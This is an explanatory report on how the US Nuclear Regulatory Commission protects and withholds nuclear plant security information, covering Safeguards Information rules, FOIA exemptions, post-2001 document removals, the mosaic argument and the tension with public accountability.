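# Secrecy of nuclear security information and the limits of public accountability

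## How nuclear plants are protected and who may know the details

Nuclear security information covers how nuclear facilities guard against sabotage and theft, including the size of a plant's guard force and the kind of attack it prepares for. In the United States, the companies that run civilian nuclear plants provide their own armed guards. A federal agency decides which attacks those guards must be able to defeat and tests whether they can. The agency publishes an outline of this system but withholds most of the details because an attacker could use them, so the public has to take the plants' security largely on trust.

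Congress set up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974 as an independent regulator of civilian nuclear materials. Its five commissioners make the rules, issue orders to companies and decide legal disputes. A company that holds an NRC licence (the licensee) is responsible for protecting its plant and needs an NRC-approved security plan before the plant may operate. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), a review by Congress's audit office, counted 104 commercial plants in 32 states.

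The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, defines a guard in *Definitions* as a uniformed person with a firearm whose main duty is to protect nuclear material or a plant. In 2003, GAO found that plant guards were limited by being private employees. Federal law barred them from having automatic weapons, and many were unsure when they could shoot or detain an intruder. Congress has since allowed the NRC to let licensees arm guards with machine guns, even where state law forbids it. Current rules also require at least ten armed responders at a reactor site, though the actual number at each plant is secret. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule, would remove that minimum.

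### Reasonable assurance of adequate protection

Licensees must run security programmes that give "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" against a specified attack, according to NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025. This legal standard has no numerical threshold. Adequate protection is the level of safety required under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which leaves the commissioners to decide what that level is. Reasonable assurance is how confident they must be that a plant reaches it. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, but may do so when requiring more than adequate protection.

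Under eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, a licensee must provide "high assurance" that its activities pose no unreasonable risk to the public. In 2016, however, the commissioners decided that high assurance was functionally equivalent to reasonable assurance, and that nobody should apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality. The 2026 proposal would write "reasonable assurance" into the rule. Under either wording, adequacy is a judgement, and outsiders need the facts behind it to check it.

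### The attack, the targets and the test

The design basis threat is the set of attacker numbers, weapons and tactics that a facility must be able to defeat. It has been in the published regulations since 1979, according to the NRC. The public version, in eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die and may come in one or more groups, possibly with an insider's help. They can carry automatic weapons and explosives and travel by land or water. The description also includes vehicle bombs and cyber attacks. It omits the number of attackers and the size of the bombs, which the NRC restricts.

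A target set is the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably seriously damage the reactor core, or would drain the used fuel pool and expose the fuel. Reactors have backup systems, so attackers would usually have to disable several things. The defenders succeed if at least one element of every set survives.

A force-on-force exercise is a mock attack that tests a plant's guards and their defensive plan. In 2025, NRC inspectors first walked the site, studied the defences and tried out attacks on a model of the plant. They then designed scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with help from active-duty members of U.S. Special Operations Command. A mock adversary force carried out the attacks using electronic equipment instead of live fire, while a second set of guards protected the plant. Each plant is inspected this way every three years. The NRC rates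 an exercise effective if the guards carried out their approved strategy and ineffective if they did not. It rates an exercise marginal if the attackers simulated the loss of part of a target set, but not all of it, before the guards stopped them. After 2028, the agency plans to observe a single exercise that the licensee conducts.

The 2026 proposal would let licensees rely on police or other off-site forces for some of their armed response, or for all of it if the commissioners approved in advance. A plant would be exempt from most of the reactor security rule if its owner could show that attackers could not achieve any target set even with no guard or operator acting against them. The NRC estimates savings of between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, nearly all of it for industry. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, argued in the NRC announcement that the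 existing rules reflect the threats and technologies of the past. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replied in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that owners would be free to weaken their defences dramatically. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October 2026, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same executive order.

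### Four tiers of information

The public tier, which anyone may read, includes the published text of the design basis threat and the yearly totals from mock attacks. In 2025, guards were effective in 30 of 33 exercises, marginal in one and ineffective in two.

Sensitive unclassified information is material that an agency withholds or restricts without classifying it. The NRC labels this material "Security-Related Information" when it concerns security. The agency put the details behind the 2025 totals in a separate, unpublished enclosure with that label. Officials, licensees and others may see such material without a security clearance if their work requires it.

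Safeguards Information is also unclassified, but it has its own statute. It includes a plant's security plan and the size, weapons and arrival times of its response forces. NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) discloses that the agency's orders after 2001 led to more patrols, among other measures, but withholds the specifics as Safeguards Information. Under eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information*, most people seeking access must pass an FBI criminal history check and a further check of their trustworthiness. They must also have a "need to know", which is a finding that they require the particular information for an authorised task. Living beside the plant does not establish a need to know. A resident who takes part in a licensing case can ask for access, but only to the information that a specific point in the case requires, and only if they have the training or knowledge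 to use it.

Classified information is the most restricted tier. Some of it is National Security Information, which officials mark Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The rest is Restricted Data, which under FindLaw's *Definitions* covers the design of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. A secret method of enriching uranium, for example, would be Restricted Data. Anyone who reads classified information needs a government clearance and a need to know. The law requires the NRC to report the results of mock attacks to two congressional committees each year, in a classified and an unclassified form.

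### The Freedom of Information Act

Since 1966 the Freedom of Information Act has let anyone ask a federal agency for its records without giving a reason. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies, and a requester who is refused can sue. One exemption covers only classified records, and four others are relevant to unclassified material on plant security.

Exemption 3 covers records that another statute requires an agency to withhold. Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act is such a statute, so requesters cannot obtain Safeguards Information. NRC's *Possible Improvements to the Level of Openness and Transparency of Information* explains that Congress allows the agency to apply only the minimum restrictions needed to protect the public or the common defence. The agency must also find that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by making theft,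 diversion or sabotage significantly more likely.

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. It matters for security because the NRC gets much of its information about a plant's defences from the company that owns them. For years the agency's rules treated a licensee's correspondence about physical protection as commercial information, whatever its commercial value. The NRC has since trimmed section 2.390 of its rules, which covers requests to withhold information. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the agency removed a provision on withholding confidential information.

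Exemption 2 concerns an agency's internal personnel rules and practices. For about thirty years, agencies also used it to withhold internal material that might help someone break the law. The Supreme Court ended that use in 2011 in *Milner v. Department of the Navy*, a case about maps of explosives storage at a naval base. The Court limited the exemption to matters such as hiring and pay.

That made Exemption 7(F) more important. It covers records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger someone's life or physical safety. The danger need not be to a named person, but the agency must have compiled the record for law enforcement purposes. Records from a break-in investigation plainly meet that condition, but it is less clear whether an engineering study that happens to reveal a weak point does.

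### What the public could see before September 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC made almost all information about its security inspections public. It put inspection reports, descriptions of violations and yearly assessments of each plant in its reading room or on its website, and it made its inspection schedules available. Residents could compare their local plant's security record with those of other plants. But security plans and the details of the design basis threat were already restricted as Safeguards Information, and for plants that make nuclear fuel, the agency published only the cover letters of its reports on material accounting. In 2004 it withdrew all security inspection results from public view, and it later restored some of them.

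The older system was open, but its security ratings were not very reliable. Every three months the NRC posted a rating for each plant, on a scale from "meeting security objectives" to "unacceptable". GAO concluded that these ratings may have overstated how secure the plants were, because inspectors recorded so many problems as "non-cited violations", which required no written reply from the licensee and no routine follow-up. In 2000 and 2001, inspectors issued 72 non-cited violations for security and no cited ones. In one case, an inspector found a guard asleep on duty for more than half an hour, and the plant kept its rating of "meeting security objectives". Readers could not have learned this from the rating alone, but they could check the rating against the published inspection reports.

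### Who judges a defence that the public cannot see

A plant's neighbours bear much of the risk if its defences fail, but they cannot judge those defences because the law keeps the necessary facts from them. The licensee and the NRC have those facts, but both also have reasons to call the defences adequate. The licensee pays for every extra guard. The NRC approved the security plan, so a finding that the plan is inadequate reflects on its own earlier decision, and the 2025 executive order behind the proposed rule directs it to cut unnecessary burdens on the industry. Either may be right when it calls a plant well protected, but its word is weaker evidence than an independent check would be.

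The mock attacks of 1991 to 2001 show how such interests can shape a test. Licensees had up to twelve months' notice, and many used it to strengthen their defences for the exercise. GAO read the reports on all 80 exercise visits. Of the 45 plants that had added guards, barriers or training beyond their security plans, 10 (22 per cent) lost at least one mock attack, compared with 19 (54 per cent) of the 35 that defended themselves as their plans specified. The groups were not random, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. Still, a licensee could drop the additions once the inspectors had left, so passing with them gave the NRC little evidence of how well the plant was normally defended.

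The NRC also left some of the attackers' permitted capabilities out of the exercises. The official who had run the programme told GAO that this was because full tests would have been too rigorous, the attackers would have won too often, and the programme might not have survived.

The NRC replied that GAO's concerns were relatively minor and that the report failed to reflect changes since September 2001. In November 2000, the NRC had stopped letting licensees add guards or barriers for the exercises, and its later exercises are more frequent and more realistic. GAO examined only how the NRC checked security, not whether any plant was secure. Even that required auditors who could read the exercise reports and question the officials in charge.

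## Safeguards Information: the legal control on plant security details

Most of what an outsider would need to judge a plant's defences is Safeguards Information. Congress created the category in 1980 by adding section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act, which directs the NRC to prohibit unauthorised disclosure of licensees' and applicants' detailed security measures and of the location of equipment vital to a plant's safety.

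Section 147 lets the NRC forbid anyone to disclose a reactor's security plan, even though the plan is not classified. The two older ways to keep a record secret did not suit these plans. Officials can generally classify information for national security only if the federal government owns, produces or controls it, and everyone who reads it then needs a government clearance. A security plan is a private company's document, and its readers include private guards and the local police who would come to their aid. The exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act let an agency refuse a request for its own copy, but they do not stop a contractor or former guard from disclosing another copy.

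Congress attached two conditions, minimum restrictions and a finding of significant harm, but left the NRC to judge whether they were met. In the notice of its October 2008 rule on Safeguards Information, the NRC made the finding of harm for all the listed types of information together. It reasoned that a leak could weaken the deterrent effect of a plant's defences and help an attacker plan, and it found that its requirements were the minimum necessary. As a result, a company that labels a security plan does not have to show that releasing that plan would help an attacker. It has to consider the harm only for less clear-cut material, such as an engineering analysis that reveals details of the site.

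The Act gives the NRC no power to prohibit disclosure of the routes and quantities of shipments of source material (chiefly natural uranium and thorium), byproduct material (mostly radioactive material made in reactors), high-level waste or used reactor fuel. People along a route can therefore learn what is shipped through their town and how much, but not when, because the NRC protects the schedule and itinerary of each shipment until ten days after the last one in the series. The line between what is protected and what is not is not entirely clear, since an itinerary presumably includes a route.

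Congress also kept two outside checks. Section 147 does not let the NRC withhold information from the responsible congressional committees, and a member of the public can ask a federal court to review the agency's decision that the section applies.

### A guard response plan under the rules

eCFR's *§ 73.22 Protection of Safeguards Information* lists as protected a reactor's safeguards contingency plan, the NRC's term for the plan for how guards would respond to an attack. It also lists patrol schedules, alarm layouts and the document that describes the attackers' characteristics for the design basis threat.

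An authorised employee of the licensee normally makes the first decision on whether the licensee's plan contains Safeguards Information. If it does, the first page must give that employee's name, title and organisation, the date of the decision and a warning of civil and criminal sanctions. Every page must carry a conspicuous marking at the top and bottom. The rule does not require a federal official to approve the label.

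The company also does not have to mark which paragraphs are sensitive. The NRC requires paragraph marking only for cover letters to and from the agency, not for the documents attached to them. This saves work, but a plan with one sensitive page looks the same as a plan with a hundred, so anyone who later wants to release the harmless parts has to read the whole plan to find them.

Someone with authorised access must control the plan while it is in use. At other times staff must lock it in a security container that does not identify its contents, and as few people as possible may know the combination. They need not lock it away in an alarm station or in a room that authorised people occupy continuously. They may copy it without asking its author, but only as much as necessary and on a machine from which outsiders could not retrieve it.

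To post the plan, the sender seals it in two envelopes. The inner one carries the recipient's name and address and the words "Safeguards Information", while the outer one gives no sign of what is inside. The sender can use ordinary first-class mail or a commercial courier with computer tracking. Electronic transmission requires a secure telephone or fax machine that the NRC has approved, or email encrypted by an approved method. The rule makes an exception for emergencies, including any security event that the licensee must report to the NRC, so guards under attack can call for help on an unapproved telephone.

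Staff may write or read the plan only on a stand-alone computer, one with no connection to any network open to unauthorised users. Unless they keep the computer itself in an approved locked container, its operating system and software must be on a removable drive that they lock away after use. They may use a laptop if they lock it up too. Before the computer returns to general use, they must make sure that nobody could recover the plan from it. It is a little odd that staff may send the plan by first-class post but may not keep it on the company's office network.

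The plan's protection has no expiry date. The plan must leave the category once it no longer meets the criteria, but the rule sets no schedule for checking. The NRC can make that decision or approve someone else's, or a holder can settle it with the person or organisation that applied the label. Whoever decides must take care that the plan would not reveal protected details when combined with other unprotected information. This is a form of the mosaic argument, the claim that harmless items should be withheld because together they reveal something harmful. It could keep an old plan secret for a long time, because the walls and alarms it describes may still be in place after the guards' orders have changed. Staff must destroy the plan when they no longer need it, so they may well shred a copy before anyone considers releasing it.

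Inspection findings about a security weakness stay secret until the licensee corrects it. Officials may then consider disclosure, but they must take into account what a series of such findings might reveal and whether other plants have similar security systems. People living near a plant may therefore never learn of a weakness, even after the plant has repaired it.

### Who may read the plan and who can be punished

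Besides the need to know and the FBI check, a reader must usually pass a background check for trustworthiness, which covers at least employment history, education and personal references. Until 2005, the NRC could require fingerprints for the FBI check only from power reactor licensees and applicants. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 extended this power to other companies that the NRC regulates, and to those that had applied for a licence or told the agency that they intended to.

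In June 2006 the NRC exempted some officials from both checks because of their jobs:

- federal, state and local officials who plan security or respond to incidents
- state employees who check whether licensees are following the NRC's security orders
- members of Congress who request the information for oversight
- certain representatives of foreign governments and organisations

The NRC found that making these people wait for checks would harm inspection and oversight and impair communication with emergency services during an attack. It also feared delays in exchanging information with other countries. The exemption does not remove the need-to-know requirement, so a sheriff still needs a reason to see the plan. It also does not help a journalist or an independent engineer who wants to assess a plant on the public's behalf.

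eCFR's *§ 73.21 Protection of Safeguards Information* extends the duty to protect the plan to anyone, inside or outside the industry, who "produces, receives, or acquires" such information, although the NRC presumes that police forces' own procedures are adequate. Guards and engineers remain bound after they leave their jobs. Anyone who breaks the rules can face a civil penalty, whether or not they work for a licensee, and a wilful violation is a felony punishable by a fine, imprisonment or both.

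The word "produces" matters most to critics of a plant, because an expert who analyses its weak points for a group of residents may create Safeguards Information without seeing a protected document. The expert must then work out whether the analysis qualifies and, if it does, lock it away. Section 147 therefore controls what outsiders may publish as well as what they may obtain.

### From security orders to the 2008 rule

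After September 2001, the NRC expanded the category of Safeguards Information mainly through orders to licensees. Section 147 permits this, and an order can take effect immediately, whereas a new regulation normally requires public notice and comment. Some orders required reactor companies to protect more types of information. Others applied to licensees that had never handled Safeguards Information before. An order in November 2003, for example, applied to certain companies that made or distributed items containing radioactive material.

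Some orders also introduced a lighter version of the controls, Safeguards Information–Modified Handling. The NRC created it for information about certain radioactive and nuclear materials that would do less harm if disclosed than information about a power reactor. Readers still need authorisation, but a locked file drawer can replace a security container. The scope of this version is now much narrower. In the current eCFR text, the detailed requirements in section 73.23 apply only to non-power reactors, such as research reactors, that have nuclear material of moderate or low strategic significance.

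The orders left the published regulations out of date. In February 2005 the NRC proposed to write the new requirements into its rules. It issued a revised proposal in October 2006 in response to comments, the Energy Policy Act and further orders. The final rule followed on 24 October 2008 and took effect in February 2009, more than five years after the order to radioactive material companies.

The 2008 rule covered more facilities than the old regulations, including research reactors and fuel plants previously left out, and also bound vendors and licence applicants. It added some emergency planning scenarios, uncorrected security weaknesses and certain details of guards' training to the list of protected information. Some companies that had previously needed to check only a reader's criminal history now had to carry out a full background check as well.

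Much of this was in force before the public could comment on it. That is understandable for the first months after the attacks, when the NRC had reason to act quickly. It is harder to justify for a system that ran on orders for years, because the statute requires the NRC to keep restrictions to a minimum, and outside comment is one of the few ways to test whether it has done so.

The NRC's own staff also handle Safeguards Information. After an April 2012 audit by its Inspector General, the NRC revised its internal directive to give staff a single point of contact for reporting a release.

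### Objections to the rule

The NRC received ten letters on the revised proposal. Six came from industry, two from states that regulate some radioactive materials under agreements with the NRC, one from a university with a research reactor and one from an individual. No advocacy group wrote in at that stage. Some commenters asked for at least a year to comply. The NRC had planned to allow 90 days and extended this to 120.

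One state raised the most far-reaching objection. It predicted that people challenging a licence would label too much of their own work as secret, because they would have to decide whether each engineering analysis qualified as Safeguards Information and could be prosecuted for wrongly disclosing it. The state suggested letting them mark a document as possibly containing Safeguards Information until independent NRC staff had decided.

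The NRC acknowledged a tendency to "err on the safe side" and promised to consider changes if excessive labelling became a problem. But it refused to remove the penalties, which it considered necessary for compliance. It also rejected the provisional label, arguing that people would use it to avoid careful analysis and that even more documents would be restricted. Authors could ask its staff for advice instead.

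That reply addresses the suggested remedy better than the problem. Disclosure can be punished, so an author who is unsure has a strong reason to apply the label. Having to lock up and encrypt every labelled document discourages labelling, but this is less of a burden for a company that already has the safes and computers than for a residents' group. Outsiders also cannot easily hold the NRC to its promise to watch for excessive labelling, since they cannot read the documents to see whether the labels are justified.

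The same state wanted these challengers to be able to ask NRC staff to release all or part of a document from control. The NRC pointed out that they could already ask for a decision on a whole document. It declined to release parts, saying that this would take substantial resources and that the rest would still need the same protection. That second point is true for someone storing the document, but a reader without access would still benefit from seeing part of it.

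Another commenter argued that the officials who preside over NRC hearings were not qualified to decide whether information met the definition, and should rule only on who could see it. The NRC confirmed that presiding officers could decide whether information met the definition and could ask for an expert to assist them. A company's label is therefore not always final, although only people who have managed to become parties to a case can challenge it this way. In response to other comments about the terms of parties' access, the NRC agreed that a separate official should review any finding that a party was untrustworthy.

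One commenter thought the rule was too narrow because ordinary licences can show which radioactive materials a company may hold and in what quantities. The NRC answered that these limits generally do not meet the definition of Safeguards Information, but that it could still withhold them if disclosure raised security concerns. The strict conditions in section 147 limit what the NRC can protect under that section, but they do not guarantee that everything else will be public.

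### The 2026 proposal on telephones and computers

In its 2008 notice, the NRC observed that people handled Safeguards Information more like classified information than like other sensitive unclassified material. In its June 2026 proposal to change the security rules, the NRC called the restrictions on electronic handling "very restrictive" and inconsistent with the information's unclassified status (NRC, 2026). It added that the design basis threat focuses on non-state attackers, which implies that plants need not protect these files against a foreign intelligence service.

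The proposal would let people discuss Safeguards Information over commercially available digital systems, provided the encryption meets a current version of FIPS 140, the federal standard for encryption equipment and software. They would no longer need separate NRC approval. The agency planned to add guidance on preventing leaks during such calls, for example by turning off recording and automatic transcription. NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) lists a revised guide to protecting Safeguards Information among the 13 drafts that accompanied the proposal.

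Licensees could also let authorised staff view the information on networked computers, which would display the files without storing them. The files would stay on a central system, which would need the security controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology specifies for Controlled Unclassified Information, the government-wide category for sensitive unclassified material. The NRC argued that stand-alone computers are a particular burden for companies designing new reactors, whose engineers want to build security into the design from the start.

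The case for this change is reasonable, but some of the NRC's arguments are stronger than others. Cybersecurity has improved since 2008, so a restriction that was necessary then may be excessive now. The information's unclassified status, however, has not changed since 1980. If that status makes the present rules too strict, it should have counted against them in 2008, when the NRC found them to be the minimum necessary. The argument about non-state attackers also depends on the assumption that a state that stole a plant's security plan would not pass it on.

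These electronic changes would make Safeguards Information easier to use for people already entitled to it, including reactor designers. They are not meant to give the public more access, and people living near a plant would have no more access to the details of its defences than before.

The rule was apparently not yet final at the start of December 2026. The NRC's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), gave 23 November as the publication date. By 1 September the date had slipped to 12 January 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). Until a final rule takes effect, licensees must keep using stand-alone computers and NRC-approved telephones.

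## The removal of public documents and the growth of sensitive unclassified labels

Safeguards Information covers a plant's guards, alarms and response plans, but most of the NRC's information about a reactor concerns its design, operation and maintenance. Before September 2001, the agency put much of this material in its online library without consistently checking whether it might help an attacker. It then became more cautious, although Congress did not change the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC relied mainly on its discretion over what to publish voluntarily and on sensitivity labels that no statute defines.

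### The closures of 2001 and 2004

In October 2001 the NRC took its whole website offline. It also closed the online library and removed documents that it thought could help terrorists, according to *Task Force Report on Public Disclosure of Security-Related Information* (2005) by Karen Cyr, the agency's general counsel, and Luis Reyes, its most senior staff official. They did not say how many documents the agency removed, so the scale of this first removal is hard to judge.

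In April 2002 the agency's staff set out a general standard for withholding information that gave a terrorist a "clear and significant benefit" in a potential attack. In May 2004 the commissioners told them to withhold anything that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" in planning or carrying one out. The second standard is much easier to meet. For example, a road map of the area around a plant would be useful to an attacker, but it would hardly be a significant benefit because anyone can buy one.

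The NRC closed the library again on 25 October 2004 and reopened it in stages. According to the NRC's list of press releases (2004), it restored various documents on 4 November, more hearing papers on 16 November and a "large number" of reactor documents on 7 December. On 30 December, in the last restoration of the year, it restored documents that included some on LES, a company that wanted to build a uranium enrichment plant in New Mexico. The NRC was taking public comments on the plant at the time. It had extended the deadline twice, to 7 January, but people still had only eight days to use the restored documents.

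The commissioners wanted staff to restore access quickly but to conduct a stricter review than the first one. In *Staff Requirements*, the commission's secretary, Annette Vietti-Cook (2004), passed on their order to make sure that any remaining questionable documents came down "this time". She also recorded their concern about a database of radioactive devices that anyone could open without a password. All staff were to receive training in what to withhold, though the commissioners reminded them that there was "great benefit" in being as open as possible.

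Closing the website did not remove the paper copies of documents that the NRC had for years kept in public libraries near reactors. In October 2006, five years after the first website closure, Congressman Bart Gordon asked whether sensitive documents were still in those libraries. The NRC (2006) replied that its chairman had ordered a review. During those five years, anyone could perhaps have read the documents at a library.

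### The test for reactor documents

The test that staff applied after the second closure comes from a paper sent to the commissioners six days before it. Reyes (2004), in *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure*, proposed that staff consider several things about a document:

- whether it would help with any plausible attack, even one outside the design basis threat
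- how much harm to the public such an attack could do
- how far the plant relies on guards and other security measures, as well as on the equipment that the document describes
- whether an attacker could get the same information from a textbook, a website or a public road
- whether others who hold the information would also keep it secret
- whether another agency has its own rules for that kind of information

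Staff could release one engineering study of a building and withhold another, depending on what each study calculates. They would release a study of whether the building would withstand the strongest winds it was designed for, because such studies use cautious assumptions to show that a structure is strong enough and do not usually show realistically how it would fail. They would withhold a study of the effect of an explosive charge on the same building, because it bears directly on an attack that could release radioactive material.

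Reyes applied the same reasoning to other subjects:

| Subject | Usually released | Usually withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Site and buildings | General layouts that show what people can see from outside | Drawings that locate equipment, doorways and stairways |
| Safety systems | General descriptions in licensing documents | Discussion of the same systems in a study of possible attacks |
| Accident risk | Studies of which failures could damage the reactor core | Detailed computer models and uncorrected weaknesses |
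| Current condition | Reports on past conditions | Reports that important safety equipment is out of service |
| Surroundings | Geography, weather and evacuation routes | Pipeline maps and some data on nearby chemical plants |

These distinctions are mostly sensible, and they leave a lot of information public. NRC's *Withholding Criteria*, a meeting handout, summarised the result as "Most Information continues to be released". Reyes was also realistic about how much withholding could protect a plant. It might hinder an attacker, but how much depended on what the attacker already knew. In some cases, he suggested, it might be better to assume the information was public and strengthen the plant's security.

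The test leaves a good deal to individual judgement, however, and staff did not always have to apply it. They entered incoming documents on fire protection and emergency planning as non-public and reviewed them for release only on request, although the guidance predicted that most would turn out not to be sensitive. In *Senseless Deprivation*, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the NRC had withheld hundreds of fire protection documents whose owners had never asked it to. The group supported withholding information that could help a saboteur, but argued that nobody had checked whether these documents contained any. The objection is strong, because fire is a safety hazard whether or not anyone attacks the plant, and because people have to know that a document exists before they can request it.

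The commissioners approved the test on 9 November 2004. A year later, NRC's *Control of Sensitive Unclassified Nonsafeguards Information Related to Nuclear Power Reactors* (2005) gave reactor licensees guidance on applying it, based on Reyes's paper. NRC's *Control of Security-Related Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information* (2005) followed in December for companies that handle other nuclear and radioactive material. These companies were to mark sensitive submissions "Security-Related Information – Withhold Under 10 CFR 2.390", citing the section of the NRC's rules on withholding.

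In answers to common questions, the NRC told companies to put this marking on every page of a sensitive application, even though most pages would contain nothing sensitive, and to add a second marking, such as a box, beside the sensitive passages. The second marking is more helpful than the marking on a security plan that is Safeguards Information, because someone preparing a public version can see what to remove.

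The NRC can also use a label to withhold a document meant to spread lessons across the industry. In November 2006 it sent many of its licensees a notice on what inspectors had learned about how reactor owners track their nuclear material. The public version, *Information Notice 2006-25* (2006), is a short statement that gives the notice's title and explains that it contains physical security information, so readers at least know what to request. The 2004 test was still the agency's guidance for reactors in January 2023, when it last reviewed its *Withholding of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Power Reactors*.

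### Whole documents and single lines

In March 2005, after a dispute over a National Academies report on used fuel, the NRC's commissioners set up a task force on what the agency could legally withhold. Its report, which Cyr and Reyes submitted that May, found that the NRC reviewed documents in two different ways. When staff screened a document for the online library, they published all of it or none of it. When someone requested the same document under the Freedom of Information Act, staff had to go through it line by line and release every part that no exemption covered.

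If one page of a 200-page study is sensitive, screening removes the whole study from the library, while a successful request might produce the other 199 pages. The task force did not object to this. It recommended that screening should, as far as practicable, withhold only documents that the agency could also withhold under the Act "either in whole or in part", a condition that a single sensitive page satisfies.

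The task force also had a legal reason to be cautious. Once the NRC has published a fact in one document, it can hardly withhold the same fact in another, so Cyr and Reyes advised that it was better to hold back a document during screening than to release something by mistake. This is good advice for an agency that wants to remain able to withhold information later, but it also gives staff a reason to withhold a document even when they are unsure that it contains anything harmful.

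### The logic of the mosaic argument

The commissioners had specifically asked the task force about the mosaic argument, which holds that individually harmless pieces of information can be dangerous together. The task force found that courts had accepted it mostly in national security cases, but also under other exemptions. In *Timken Co. v. U.S. Customs Service* (1980), for example, a court allowed the government to withhold figures on sales between a parent company and its subsidiary. The figures did not reveal the company's production costs, but someone could have worked them out by combining the figures with other available information.

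The argument is sound in a case like this, where someone who had the missing sales figures could calculate the secret costs. Withholding the sales figures protects the costs as long as nobody can get those figures elsewhere. The executive order on classified information that the task force quoted is similar. It allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items only if the collection reveals an additional connection that meets the standard for secrecy and that the separate items do not reveal.

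A looser version claims only that an item might be useful to someone who has other, unspecified items. Almost any fact about a plant would meet that description. The claim is also practically impossible to check, since 100 documents can form 4,950 pairs, not counting larger combinations. An official who relies on it need not identify the secret at risk, and a person who wants the document cannot easily prove that there isn't one.

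The task force did not allow the NRC to use the mosaic argument to withhold information that was readily available to the public, and it understood that agencies across the government used the argument sparingly. But its criteria did not require conclusive proof that a release would compromise protected information. They also let officials withhold material that was merely similar to something already released, and treat information as non-public if it had once been public but was now hard to find. In principle, the NRC could therefore remove a document from its library, wait until copies became scarce and then use the mosaic argument to refuse a request for it.

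The mosaic argument is also concerned only with attackers, though other readers combine harmless items in the same way. A resident might compare ten years of inspection reports to see whether a plant keeps having the same problem. That pattern may be the most useful information in the reports, both for the resident and for an attacker. The task force recognised that the NRC often has to weigh the public benefit of a release against the risk, and gave the example of evacuation routes. Terrorists could use them, but an evacuation plan is of little use to residents who have never seen it.

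### The uranium spill at Erwin

Nuclear Fuel Services, in Erwin, Tennessee, makes reactor fuel for the US Navy from highly enriched uranium. In 2004 the Energy Department's Office of Naval Reactors asked the NRC to designate information about the company and BWX Technologies, a similar company in Virginia, as "Official Use Only". The NRC responded by withholding all information from its inspections of such plants, on safety as well as security, and removed more than 1,740 documents from its public archive.

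On 6 March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at the Erwin plant, first into a glovebox (a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall) and then onto the floor. The main danger was a nuclear chain reaction, which can start by itself if enough solution collects in a suitable shape. The NRC later concluded that a chain reaction could have started in the glovebox or in a nearby elevator pit, and that it would probably have seriously harmed or killed at least one worker. No chain reaction started, and nobody was hurt.

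The NRC did not tell the public about the spill for more than a year. In February 2007 it ordered the company to improve its safety practices, and it withheld that order too. People affected by such an order can normally ask for a hearing, but nobody in Erwin could contest an order they did not know about. The spill became public later in 2007, through the agency's yearly report to Congress on the most serious events involving the facilities and materials it regulates.

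Two senior members of the House of Representatives, John Dingell and Bart Stupak, criticised the secrecy that July, and the NRC released the order. The commissioners then directed staff to remove the sensitive parts of many of the safety documents withheld since 2004 and publish the rest. Staff had to review three years' worth of documents line by line, which the blanket label had allowed them to avoid. The agency had finished by the time of its 2008 account.

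A description of the spill could have left out the details of the Navy's fuel, which the Office of Naval Reactors had a reasonable interest in protecting. Under the NRC's guidance for power reactors, staff normally published inspection findings unless they concerned security or an uncorrected weakness that an attacker could use. People living near a power reactor would probably have heard about a similar accident much sooner. The guidance did not apply to fuel plants, where the label covered everything about a company, regardless of what a particular document contained.

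### Labels across the government

The NRC's caution was part of a wider change in federal policy. In October 2001 Attorney General John Ashcroft told agencies to consider carefully the interests that secrecy protects before releasing anything an exemption allowed them to withhold. He promised that the Justice Department would defend their refusals unless they lacked a sound legal basis or put other agencies' records at risk. On 19 March 2002 the White House chief of staff, Andrew Card, urged agencies to protect any information that could reasonably be expected to help someone develop or use weapons of mass destruction.

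Card's memorandum came with guidance from the Justice Department and the National Archives office that oversees classification. The guidance covered classified information, information that was declassified or had never been classified, and "sensitive but unclassified" information. For the last category, it told agencies to give "full and careful consideration" to every exemption that might apply. It did not define the category, so each agency could decide what was sensitive and what to call it.

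In 2006, GAO surveyed 26 agencies and found 56 different labels for sensitive unclassified information, 16 of which belonged to a single agency. The same year, the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that campaigns for open records, examined 37 agencies and found 28 distinct policies. The counts differ partly because one policy can cover several labels. Congressional Research Service (2006) surveyed the controls on sensitive scientific and technical information and used the NRC to illustrate how complex the issue had become.

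The NRC's system illustrates this complexity. The agency called the whole category Sensitive Unclassified Non-Safeguards Information, or SUNSI. According to NRC's *Policy Revision* (2005), staff planned to add an eighth group for two Energy Department labels, including one for naval nuclear propulsion. When a document fell into more than one group, the NRC required employees to follow the most restrictive rules that applied.

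### Why labels multiply

An official may face serious consequences for publishing a document that later helps an attacker, but usually faces none for labeling a harmless one. Unnecessary labeling harms readers, who often never find out about it. GAO found in 2006 that most agencies did not limit who could apply a label, train employees to apply one, or check how well the practice was working. A sensible employee who is unsure about a document will therefore often label it.

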